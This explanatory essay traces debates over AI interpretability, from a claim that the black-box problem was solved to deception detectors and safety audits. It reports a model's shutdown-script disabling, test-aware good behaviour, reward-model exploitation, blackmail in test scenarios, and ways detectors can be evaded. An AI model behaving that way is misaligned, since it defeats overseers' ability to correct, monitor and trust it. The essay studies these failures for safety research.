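Four days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order on AI. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024) explains that the order would require companies developing certain powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. The signatories feared that the order would stifle startups and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can use and change. They also thought the order's term for the models it covered, "dual-use foundation model", was too broad.

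The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter. So did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. The Press Herald also lists the heads of the AI startups Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify.

Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to US senators a month later. Casado (2023) wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, prepared for a forum on December 6, that advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem". The firm also repeated the sentence from the letter in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024), which was studying large language models and reported in February. Parts of that evidence, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, match Casado's statement almost word for word, with Britain in place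 of America. The three documents therefore repeat the same argument and are not separate assessments of the research.

In the Senate statement, the claim that the industry had solved the black-box problem comes at the end of a passage on security. Casado argues that open-source software is safer because thousands or even millions of people can search the code for flaws. This works for ordinary software because programmers can read it. But a published language model consists mostly of parameters, and a person can't spot a dangerous tendency in them the way a programmer spots a bad line of code. The black-box objection therefore threatened the firm's main safety argument for open models, and the claim was a one-sentence answer to it.

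The firm could have made a better argument, which is that open models such as GPT-2 let people outside the companies do interpretability research, even if that research is far from finished. Casado's statement mentions that academics need open models, but as a separate point.

The case for open models also did not depend on anyone being able to read them. The NTIA, the US agency that examined open models under the executive order, listed misuse and the lack of monitoring among their risks when it asked for public comment. In July 2024 it still advised the government not to restrict them for the time being, because it had not found enough evidence to justify restrictions.

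### Rebuttals and admissions

Much of what researchers and signatories said about the claim appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Neel Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

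Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024) went further, asserting that no AI researcher would support the claim. LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, had signed the letter that contained it, but signing a long political letter is weak evidence of agreement with every sentence. Carmack, for example, said in June 2024 that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, called the sentence "clearly incorrect", and added that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim was untrue.

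As far as Yudkowsky and Soares knew, neither the firm nor any signatory had contacted either government to correct the record. Both are committed opponents of the firm on AI policy, so their account deserves some caution, but its most damaging parts are the other side's own admissions. In December 2024, after helping to defeat SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of large models, Casado told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he "clearly" had a bias. He thought he should have a voice on regulation but should not drive the discussion.

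A demonstration from late 2024 shows some of what researchers could do a year after the letter. Many language models were then saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the neurons that were most active when it made this mistake. The lab had already collected texts that activated each neuron and trained another AI to summarise them. Some of the summaries mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

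Yudkowsky applauded, because he had never before seen anyone trace a language model's mistake to something inside it and fix it. He also pointed out that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. The engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could have explained the complete meaning of every number in it. The supplement's guess is that interpretability researchers had come between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to handle the big problems in AI. A range that wide is an impression rather than a measurement, but Transluce's success required a specialised tool to explain one arithmetic error in a fairly small model with public parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the problem being solved.

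### What each side concluded about GPT-4

No researcher on either side of the dispute thought anyone could verify that GPT-4 was safe, though most agreed it was not yet dangerous enough to need verification. Yudkowsky said this about GPT-4 itself, and Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it did not believe "the systems available today pose an imminent concern". Neither had examined GPT-4's internals. They based their judgments on what such models could do, so their reassurance would hold only until models became more capable.

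The sceptics disagreed about how to prepare for that. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted development to stop, while Segerie preferred to rely on other evidence, such as models' written reasoning. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, at Redwood, turned to what they called AI control, which means designing safeguards for a model that may be deceptive and testing whether they would hold.

In *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI and what DC could do*, a July 2023 interview, the journalist Ezra Klein said that "we're going to slow you down" was not a winning political position. He preferred to make developers achieve something before they could release a product. He thought it might be possible to win a political fight for a required level of interpretability, even though this would in effect rule out all the major systems of the day.

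Andreessen Horowitz told the government that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. If that had been true, developers could easily have complied with Klein's proposed law requiring them to explain their models. Nobody could meet that requirement, so the law would have amounted to a ban.

Proponents of interpretability treated verification as a goal for later, more dangerous models, and present models as practice. They could therefore agree with almost everything the sceptics said about GPT-4 and still expect the research to succeed. Their position was hard to test in 2023 because it depended on models that did not yet exist, so what the companies promised to do, and by when, is important.

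### Anthropic's "big, risky bet"

In its March 2023 statement, Anthropic described mechanistic interpretability as "a big, risky bet". It hoped researchers might eventually do something like a code review of a model, which would either find unsafe parts or "provide strong guarantees of safety". The company did not promise a result or a date, and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

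Anthropic was betting on interpretability because it expected its other safety methods to make test results hard to interpret. It was working on ways to supervise models with the help of AI, and to reward them for following a sound process instead of just getting the right result. If these methods worked, the models would seem aligned even on very hard tests, including ones that deliberately tempted them to misbehave. That could mean that safety was easy, or that the models were deceptively aligned and had learned to pass the tests. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart was "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

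On this reasoning, interpretability becomes more necessary as models behave better in tests, because there are fewer visible signs that something is wrong. This is a strong argument for doing the research, but not a reason to expect it to succeed. Anthropic acknowledged that safety might prove unsolvable, in which case its job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm.

Anthropic also made a firmer promise in the statement, saying it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if they met safety standards. It kept this promise on September 19, 2023, with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels with stricter requirements at each higher one. Claude was then at the second level. Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for the fourth, but said they might include using interpretability to show from a model's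 mechanisms that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. It described this as an unsolved research problem.

Anthropic never turned that "might" into a requirement. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it asked for a broader argument that the risks from misaligned models were acceptably low. Interpretability evidence could be part of that argument, alongside evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had also dropped the policy's central promise, to hold back a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

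Anthropic's research continued, moving from 512 neurons to features and circuits in its commercial models. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) discusses a new interpretability paper that the company published that July. Researchers can sometimes find an unsafe mechanism and show that it affects behaviour, which partly fulfils one of the two hopes for a code review. The other was a strong guarantee of safety, which they have not achieved, and the target that Amodei described in April 2025 no longer included one.

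### OpenAI's four-year plan

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, and set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then use many copies of it to do the rest of the work.

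OpenAI intended to check the result partly through automated interpretability. Researchers would search automatically for bad behaviour and "problematic internals". To test the whole process, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods detected them. Two months earlier, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and most of the explanations were poor, so the plan relied on a technique that would have to improve a great deal. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI.

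The team lasted less than a year of its four-year plan, which was due to end in July 2027. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told the press that it had never received the promised fifth.

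In June 2024, former members of the team, including Gao, Sutskever and Leike, published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations. OpenAI had access that outsiders lacked, so the researchers could try to list the contents of the model at the centre of the dispute. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

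That figure fits the sceptics' estimates. Greenblatt's standard was 90% of the training compute, and the autoencoder preserved about 10%, before anyone had explained what the features meant. By his reasoning, the missing part could include much of what made GPT-4 more capable than earlier models. OpenAI thought that a complete map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. OpenAI had the best access to GPT-4, and it was still at this stage seven months after Andreessen Horowitz had told the President that the problem was resolved.

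### Whether the laboratories encouraged the misreading

Stephen Casper thought the AI companies were partly to blame. When Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, he criticised how the company presented such research and cited the Andreessen Horowitz claim as an example of the false impressions this could create.

One reader called this unfair because Anthropic's researchers, despite making some doubtful claims about how much their work helped safety, had never suggested that interpretability was solved. That same day, Olah had told *The New York Times* that "lots of other challenges" remained, and the new paper said its authors were unsure whether they were measuring what they really cared about. Another participant thought that the firm had lied to governments and that Anthropic's publicity had nothing to do with it.

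Casper accepted that Olah's team had described the remaining work well. But he argued that when people in government come to believe interpretability is solved, somebody has to ask where they got the idea. He suspected that sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed. He wanted researchers to write defensively, so that people with an interest in misusing their statements would find it harder, although he admitted that this was an annoying request and might not be worth the effort.

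The dates don't fit his example well, because that sentence comes from the May 2024 paper and the letter to Biden was written six months earlier. Earlier publicity could have played a part. OpenAI had titled its May 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and that October Anthropic presented the main remaining obstacle as engineering rather than science. A hurried reader could take either to mean that the hard part was over. But the letter cited no research, and Carmack's remarks suggest that at least one signatory had barely read it. I know of no evidence that anyone at the firm had read this work.

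Researchers have also told policy audiences plainly that it is hard to know why a model behaves as it does. On a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, an Anthropic researcher compared a model to a trained horse whose rider may not know why it has stopped and can't find out by asking it.

Casper's request is easier to defend than his explanation of the letter. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within about five years, and Wiblin wrote of the "enormous hype" around it. More people now read only the summaries of papers. In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, the sentence Casper objected to is in the list of key results near the top. The admission that the list of features is probably "orders of magnitude short" comes much later, in the discussion of limitations, where an adviser with only ten minutes to read is unlikely to find it.

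## Partial understanding as evidence for release decisions

Besides pointing to automation and the hope that findings would carry over between models, proponents of interpretability argued to sceptics that the research could matter long before it was complete. A company about to release a model has to decide using whatever evidence it has, and even a partial understanding of the model's internals might change the decision.

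### Checking random parts of a model

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) had already described one such use, which Segerie later criticised along with other reasons for interpretability on the list. Nanda thought that checking a model only for deception was "a much lower bar" than establishing that it is safe, as a full audit would have to do. He suggested that researchers might reach this bar by looking at random parts of the model and identifying the features and circuits there. He saw this as a fallback in case interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. When a small discussion group rated the 19 reasons on the list, this one came second.

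How well a random check works depends on how many parts of the model take part in the deception. Suppose it involves 100 of the 12 million live features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Reading 10,000 features at random would give an 8% chance of finding at least one of the 100, and reading 120,000 would give a 63% chance. The reader would also have to recognise that the feature was involved in deception. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie did not see how reverse-engineering a random circuit, such as the one for repeated names, would reveal anything about deception.

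Nanda was hopeful because training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. A model might therefore become very good at deceiving people in conversation without learning to hide anything from someone who reads its activations. He wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no clue how to think a deceptive thought without their noticing. Others in the group thought a model might avoid detection by acting out of habit and rarely thinking about deception directly. A later commenter reversed the analogy, suggesting that people inspecting a very capable AI might be more like five-year-olds trying to read an adult's mind.

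It was also unclear what an audit would change. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2022 that if an audit finds nothing wrong with a safe model, the company could have skipped the audit. If the audit finds a danger, the company holds the model back, but a less careful competitor may release something similar. Charlie Steiner added that an audit helps only developers who can fix what they find. A developer who retrains a model without knowing why the first attempt failed will probably fail the same way again. In March 2023 Shah decided that he had understated the value of audits, because competitors who know that a company checks its models thoroughly may feel less pressure to race it.

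The new tools Shah hoped for would strengthen other safety methods, such as debate, in which AI models argue against each other and a judge decides. A debater could challenge what its opponent was thinking about as well as what it said, although Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to cross-examination. Another tool might identify the fact a model's decision depends on. Testers could then write a situation in which that fact changes but the right decision stays the same, and see whether the model still decides correctly. After an accident, the same tool could help establish whether the model had deceived anyone or had merely lacked information.

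He rarely tried to work backwards from these uses to particular experiments, because he thought nobody could predict which tools would emerge. But he wanted more attempts to use interpretability on practical tasks. He wrote that a practical task "keeps you honest", because people who misunderstand the model will fail at it.

### Testing what the developer understands

Evan Hubinger wanted understanding a model to be a condition of releasing it. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), posted within days of GPT-4's launch, he welcomed tests like ARC's as a way to measure a model's capabilities but doubted that they could ever establish its inclinations.

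A model can fake good behaviour more easily than it can fake incompetence. If testers suspect a model is hiding an ability, they can train it on the task, and the training will push it to perform as well as it can. A model that only pretends to be well behaved already gets a good score, so the training has nothing to correct. In a follow-up that July, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger again expected behavioural tests to be adequate for capabilities but not for alignment.

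Hubinger also worried that if companies and regulators settled on behavioural tests as the standard, people would equate passing them with being safe, and it might become almost impossible to get companies to work on deception. He proposed instead that a developer should have to demonstrate that it understood what kind of model it had trained and why the training had produced it. The more capable the model was in ordinary tests, the more understanding the developer would have to show. Any method of gaining that understanding would count, not only mechanistic interpretability. Hubinger thought the public would find this reasonable, because other industries do not normally deploy powerful systems that they don't understand.

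The difficulty was that nobody knew how to demonstrate such understanding. Hubinger considered several existing techniques and found all of them insufficient:

- Causal scrubbing, Redwood's test of explanations, would accept the useless explanation that every part of the model matters for everything.
- In an auditing game, investigators try to discover how models differ or what somebody has planted in one of them. This tests the investigators' tools, not their understanding of the model that a company wants to release.
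- A developer could predict how its model will behave in new situations. But it could do so by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either of them.

Testers also cannot check predictions in the case that matters most. A deceptive model might behave well until it sees evidence that testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

A reader from Redwood replied that the group was already working on the first objection by penalising long explanations and having an adversary look for parts of the model that an explanation had wrongly dismissed as unimportant. Hubinger suggested another test, in which the developer has to remove a particular behaviour only by deleting training data. Success would show that the developer knew what the model had learned from which examples, though he agreed that retraining a large model for this would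 cost too much. He also suggested that if AI progress was slow enough, it might be enough to require an explanation of every failure after it happened.

Any test would have to cover the worst case, because understanding that holds only for average inputs has the same weakness as a behavioural evaluation. Hubinger knew of no clear example of anyone understanding a model well enough to catch its dangerous failures, so in 2023 his standard would have blocked every frontier model regulators applied it to.

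### Reading honesty from the top down

Looking for a single property takes much less understanding than that. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) presented a general procedure for doing so. The team, led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that anyone could fully explain a network in terms of circuits, even in principle, citing evidence that some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers. But they thought top-down methods could already achieve many of the safety goals of mechanistic interpretability.

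To find a direction for honesty, they proceed as follows:

1. They take a set of true statements and instruct the model to talk about each one honestly, and then dishonestly.
2. They record the model's activations at each token of the response under both instructions.
3. They subtract one set of activations from the other and calculate the direction in which the differences vary most. They call this direction the reading vector.

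Researchers score a new piece of text by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the reading vector and adding up the results. With two neurons and a reading vector of (0.8, 0.6), activations of (5, 0) would score 4 and activations of (1, −2) would score −0.4, so the second text would look less honest. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find a reading vector.

On new examples, the team could use the honesty direction to identify which instruction the model had received with over 90% accuracy. They then built a lie detector by adding up the scores from the middle 20 layers. In one scenario, a student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and has to report the grade. The model reported the D−. When the researchers added that the student couldn't afford a bad grade, the model reported a B+ and the detector reacted much more strongly. The detector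 wasn't needed to catch this lie, because the model admitted it in the next sentence.

The detector also reacted when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in a harmless output. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that such an indicator might not reliably track intent.

Their main result concerns TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Researchers usually score a multiple-choice question by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The team compared this method with asking the model how true each answer is and with reading a truthfulness direction from its activations. They used three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model and three sets of examples for finding the direction.

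| Model size | Usual scoring | Asking the model | Reading its activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

For the smallest model, reading the activations was far better than asking the model. Asking the two larger models achieved most of the same gain without access to their internals.

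The researchers could also change the answers by adding a direction to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter model, which raised its accuracy under the usual scoring from 35.9% to 54.0%. Telling the model to be truthful hadn't helped. They concluded that the models often know the right answer and are dishonest about it. A less dramatic explanation is that a model trained to imitate human writing repeats misconceptions because people do.

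Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt such a detector. They tried several ways of finding a direction that distinguishes better outcomes from worse ones. The direction that predicted best had little or no effect on the model's behaviour when they strengthened or suppressed it. A detector can therefore score very well by tracking something that only correlates with the property of interest, and it may fail when that correlation no longer holds. The same could be true of the honesty detector, because its examples came from a model that was following an instruction to lie, whereas a deceptively aligned model would lie for its own reasons.

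### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptively aligned, and has a detector that gives a false alarm on 5% of honest models. How much a clean result should reassure the developer depends on the miss rate, the share of deceptive models that the detector fails to flag. For a miss rate of *m*, Bayes' rule gives

chance of deception after a clean result = 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9 × 0.95).

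| Miss rate | Chance of deception after a clean result | Chance of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 69% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the detector flags 5% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones, so its result gives no information about whether a model is deceptive. Between the first row and the third, the chance of deception after an alarm falls only from 69% to 53%, while the chance after a clean result rises nearly fiftyfold. If false alarms are rare, a developer can therefore act on an alarm with only a rough idea of the miss rate. Researchers can also investigate an alarm further, but a clean result leaves them nothing to follow up.

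Now suppose that the detector misses only 1% of the deceptive models on which its makers tested it, but that there is a 10% chance that real deception looks different and the detector can't detect it. The average miss rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 95%, or 10.4%, and a clean result leaves a 1.2% chance of deception. Even ten clean results leave a 1.1% chance, because a detector that can't detect this kind of deception will fail every time. The chance that the method doesn't work on this model at all limits how much reassurance the tests can give, and nobody knows what that chance is. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had arrived at a similar, tenfold limit by judgement.

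Measuring the miss rate would require models known to be deceptive. Researchers can make some by deliberately training bad behaviour into a model, but *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* explains why these may be poor substitutes. If researchers are limited to simple training methods, the deception they produce could be much easier to detect than deception that arises naturally. If they can use any method, they can optimise the models against the detector and defeat tools that would have caught a real case. The measured miss rate could therefore be too low or too high, and nobody could tell which.

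One participant in the dialogue suggested using interpretability only as an alarm. If researchers ask a model an innocuous question and see "all of the murder and deception-associated neurons firing", they have learned something, even though the method would miss most forms of deception. The sceptics agreed this was worth trying, but said a simple probe would work better than a catalogue of neurons or features.

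### An audit with a planted objective

In March 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a model without knowing what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit flaws it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing the scoring system.

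Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, as outside researchers had to do with GPT-4, and it did not find the objective.

The three successful teams could examine both the model's activations and its training data, so the exercise can't show how much each contributed. This makes it weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. The data may have mattered more, since searching them worked well on its own in Anthropic's later audit of a similar model. An outside auditor may have access to neither the activations nor the data. Four teams and one planted objective are also too few to estimate how often an audit would miss objectives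 that nobody planted.

It did give researchers a way to compare methods on a problem with a known answer. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends such exercises because they are "fundamentally about whether we can understand what's going on inside a model".

### When Claude recognised the tests

Anthropic used internal evidence in a release decision later in 2025. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

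Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better. The team understood very little of what was happening in the rest of the model.

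Sonnet 4.5 did behave well in every behavioural test, and its written remarks about being tested were a clue that anyone could read. But the tests couldn't measure how much that awareness mattered, which Lindsey's team found a way to estimate.

It is harder to say how far to trust the estimate. Subtracting a direction may disturb the model in other ways, so some of the 8% could be a side effect. In a similar Anthropic experiment, random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lindsey's team also tried several directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it any more likely to resort to blackmail. An auditor who had tried only one of those might have concluded that awareness of the tests made no difference. The intervention reduced the model's awareness only partially, so the remaining awareness could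 still have been hiding misbehaviour. The 8% rate also comes from scenarios that testers designed to tempt the model, so it doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave with ordinary users.

In terms of the Bayesian example, the experiment showed that the behavioural test, an existing detector, had a higher miss rate than its clean result suggested. That is useful to know before a release, even if the true rate is still unknown.

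Lindsey's team then audited Claude Opus 4.5 and examined whether an instance of deception was malicious. Anthropic's later method of describing activations in words also detected some awareness of tests that the model's writing did not show, though in the blackmail test the writing showed more awareness than the method detected.

### Google DeepMind's case studies

The Sonnet 4.5 audit is the opening example in Google DeepMind's account of why its interpretability team stopped aiming for complete explanations. Progress towards that goal, including the team's own, had been disappointing. The team now starts from a concrete safety problem and chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should indicate progress on that problem. It then tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

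In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal when a message warned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers explained this apparent self-protection by reading the model's written reasoning, without having to examine its activations. They found that it was confused about which instruction came first, finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

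The table lists what worked in this and other examples that the team discusses.

| Problem | What worked |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently in tests | Subtracting a direction from its activations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro disables a shutdown script | Reading its reasoning and changing the prompt |
| Finding odd behaviour in Gemini 3 Pro | Reading transcripts from its training |
| Every training example contains a misleading cue | Removing unwanted concepts from the activations during training |
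| Explaining why a model makes up facts about some names | Sparse autoencoder features for names it recognises |

Reading the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts was enough to find some awareness of being evaluated and signs of apparent frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". The misleading cue is a better case for working with the model's internals. The usual remedy is to fix the training data, but the researchers were trying to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data.

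The team once assumed that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than methods that don't. It no longer believes this, because both kinds provide useful evidence and both can mislead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk Nanda gave the day after publication, starts its argument from case studies like these.

The sceptics of 2023 could claim some of this as support. Segerie had predicted that people would find most problems by ordinary prompting, and in the Gemini shutdown case they did. But prompting worked there because the model wrote down its confusion. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, as AISI found in 2026, similar puzzles may be harder to solve with prompting.

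The team also acknowledges that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still fail to detect strategic deception. Choosing tasks with clear feedback therefore still leaves the miss rate unknown, because the feedback comes from cases researchers already know how to recognise.

### Whether internal evidence should decide a release

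Nanda no longer expected any single method to rule out deception. In a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he recommended combining many imperfect methods. He told 80,000 Hours that each method should add some confidence, and that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

A second method adds less evidence if it fails in the same cases as the first. If two detectors like the one above each have a 10% chance of missing real deception, and they miss it for unrelated reasons, two clean results reduce the chance of deception from 10% to about 0.1%. If they always miss it together, two clean results reduce it only to 1.1%. Two probes trained on the same examples of instructed lying probably fail in nearly the same cases. The failures of a probe and a search of the training data should be closer to independent,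 although nobody has measured this.

Practical success can also hide how little a method explains. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* discusses tools that answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. Such a tool might report that the model was thinking about being evaluated when the activations contain no such thought. The essay calls these tools closer to "a learned interface over activations" than to an explanation of the mechanism. They may still be useful, but according to the essay, researchers should be honest about whether they are trying to understand the model or to improve a score.

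Partial understanding of a model's internals is a better reason to stop a release than to approve one. If an interpretability tool reports a hidden motive, other people can check the report by changing the prompt, searching the training data or intervening on the activations. The limits of partial understanding matter most when the tool finds nothing, because there is then no particular claim to check.

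Making a detector the deciding test for release would also change how developers respond to it. Suppose a company's training process always produces deceptive models, and its detector misses 10% of them. If the company retrains after every alarm and releases the first model that passes, it will release a deceptive model after ten attempts on average. The company will have used the detector to select a model that evades it, even though the detector is no less accurate than before. Steiner's point about the coin applies here, because developers should look for the cause of an alarm before they train again.

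METR examined a real safety argument of this sort in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed in the risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so the methods' miss rate was still unknown.

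METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Although Anthropic could examine its models' internals, METR's agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. People had reassured themselves about GPT-4 in the same way in 2023, without being able to examine its internals.
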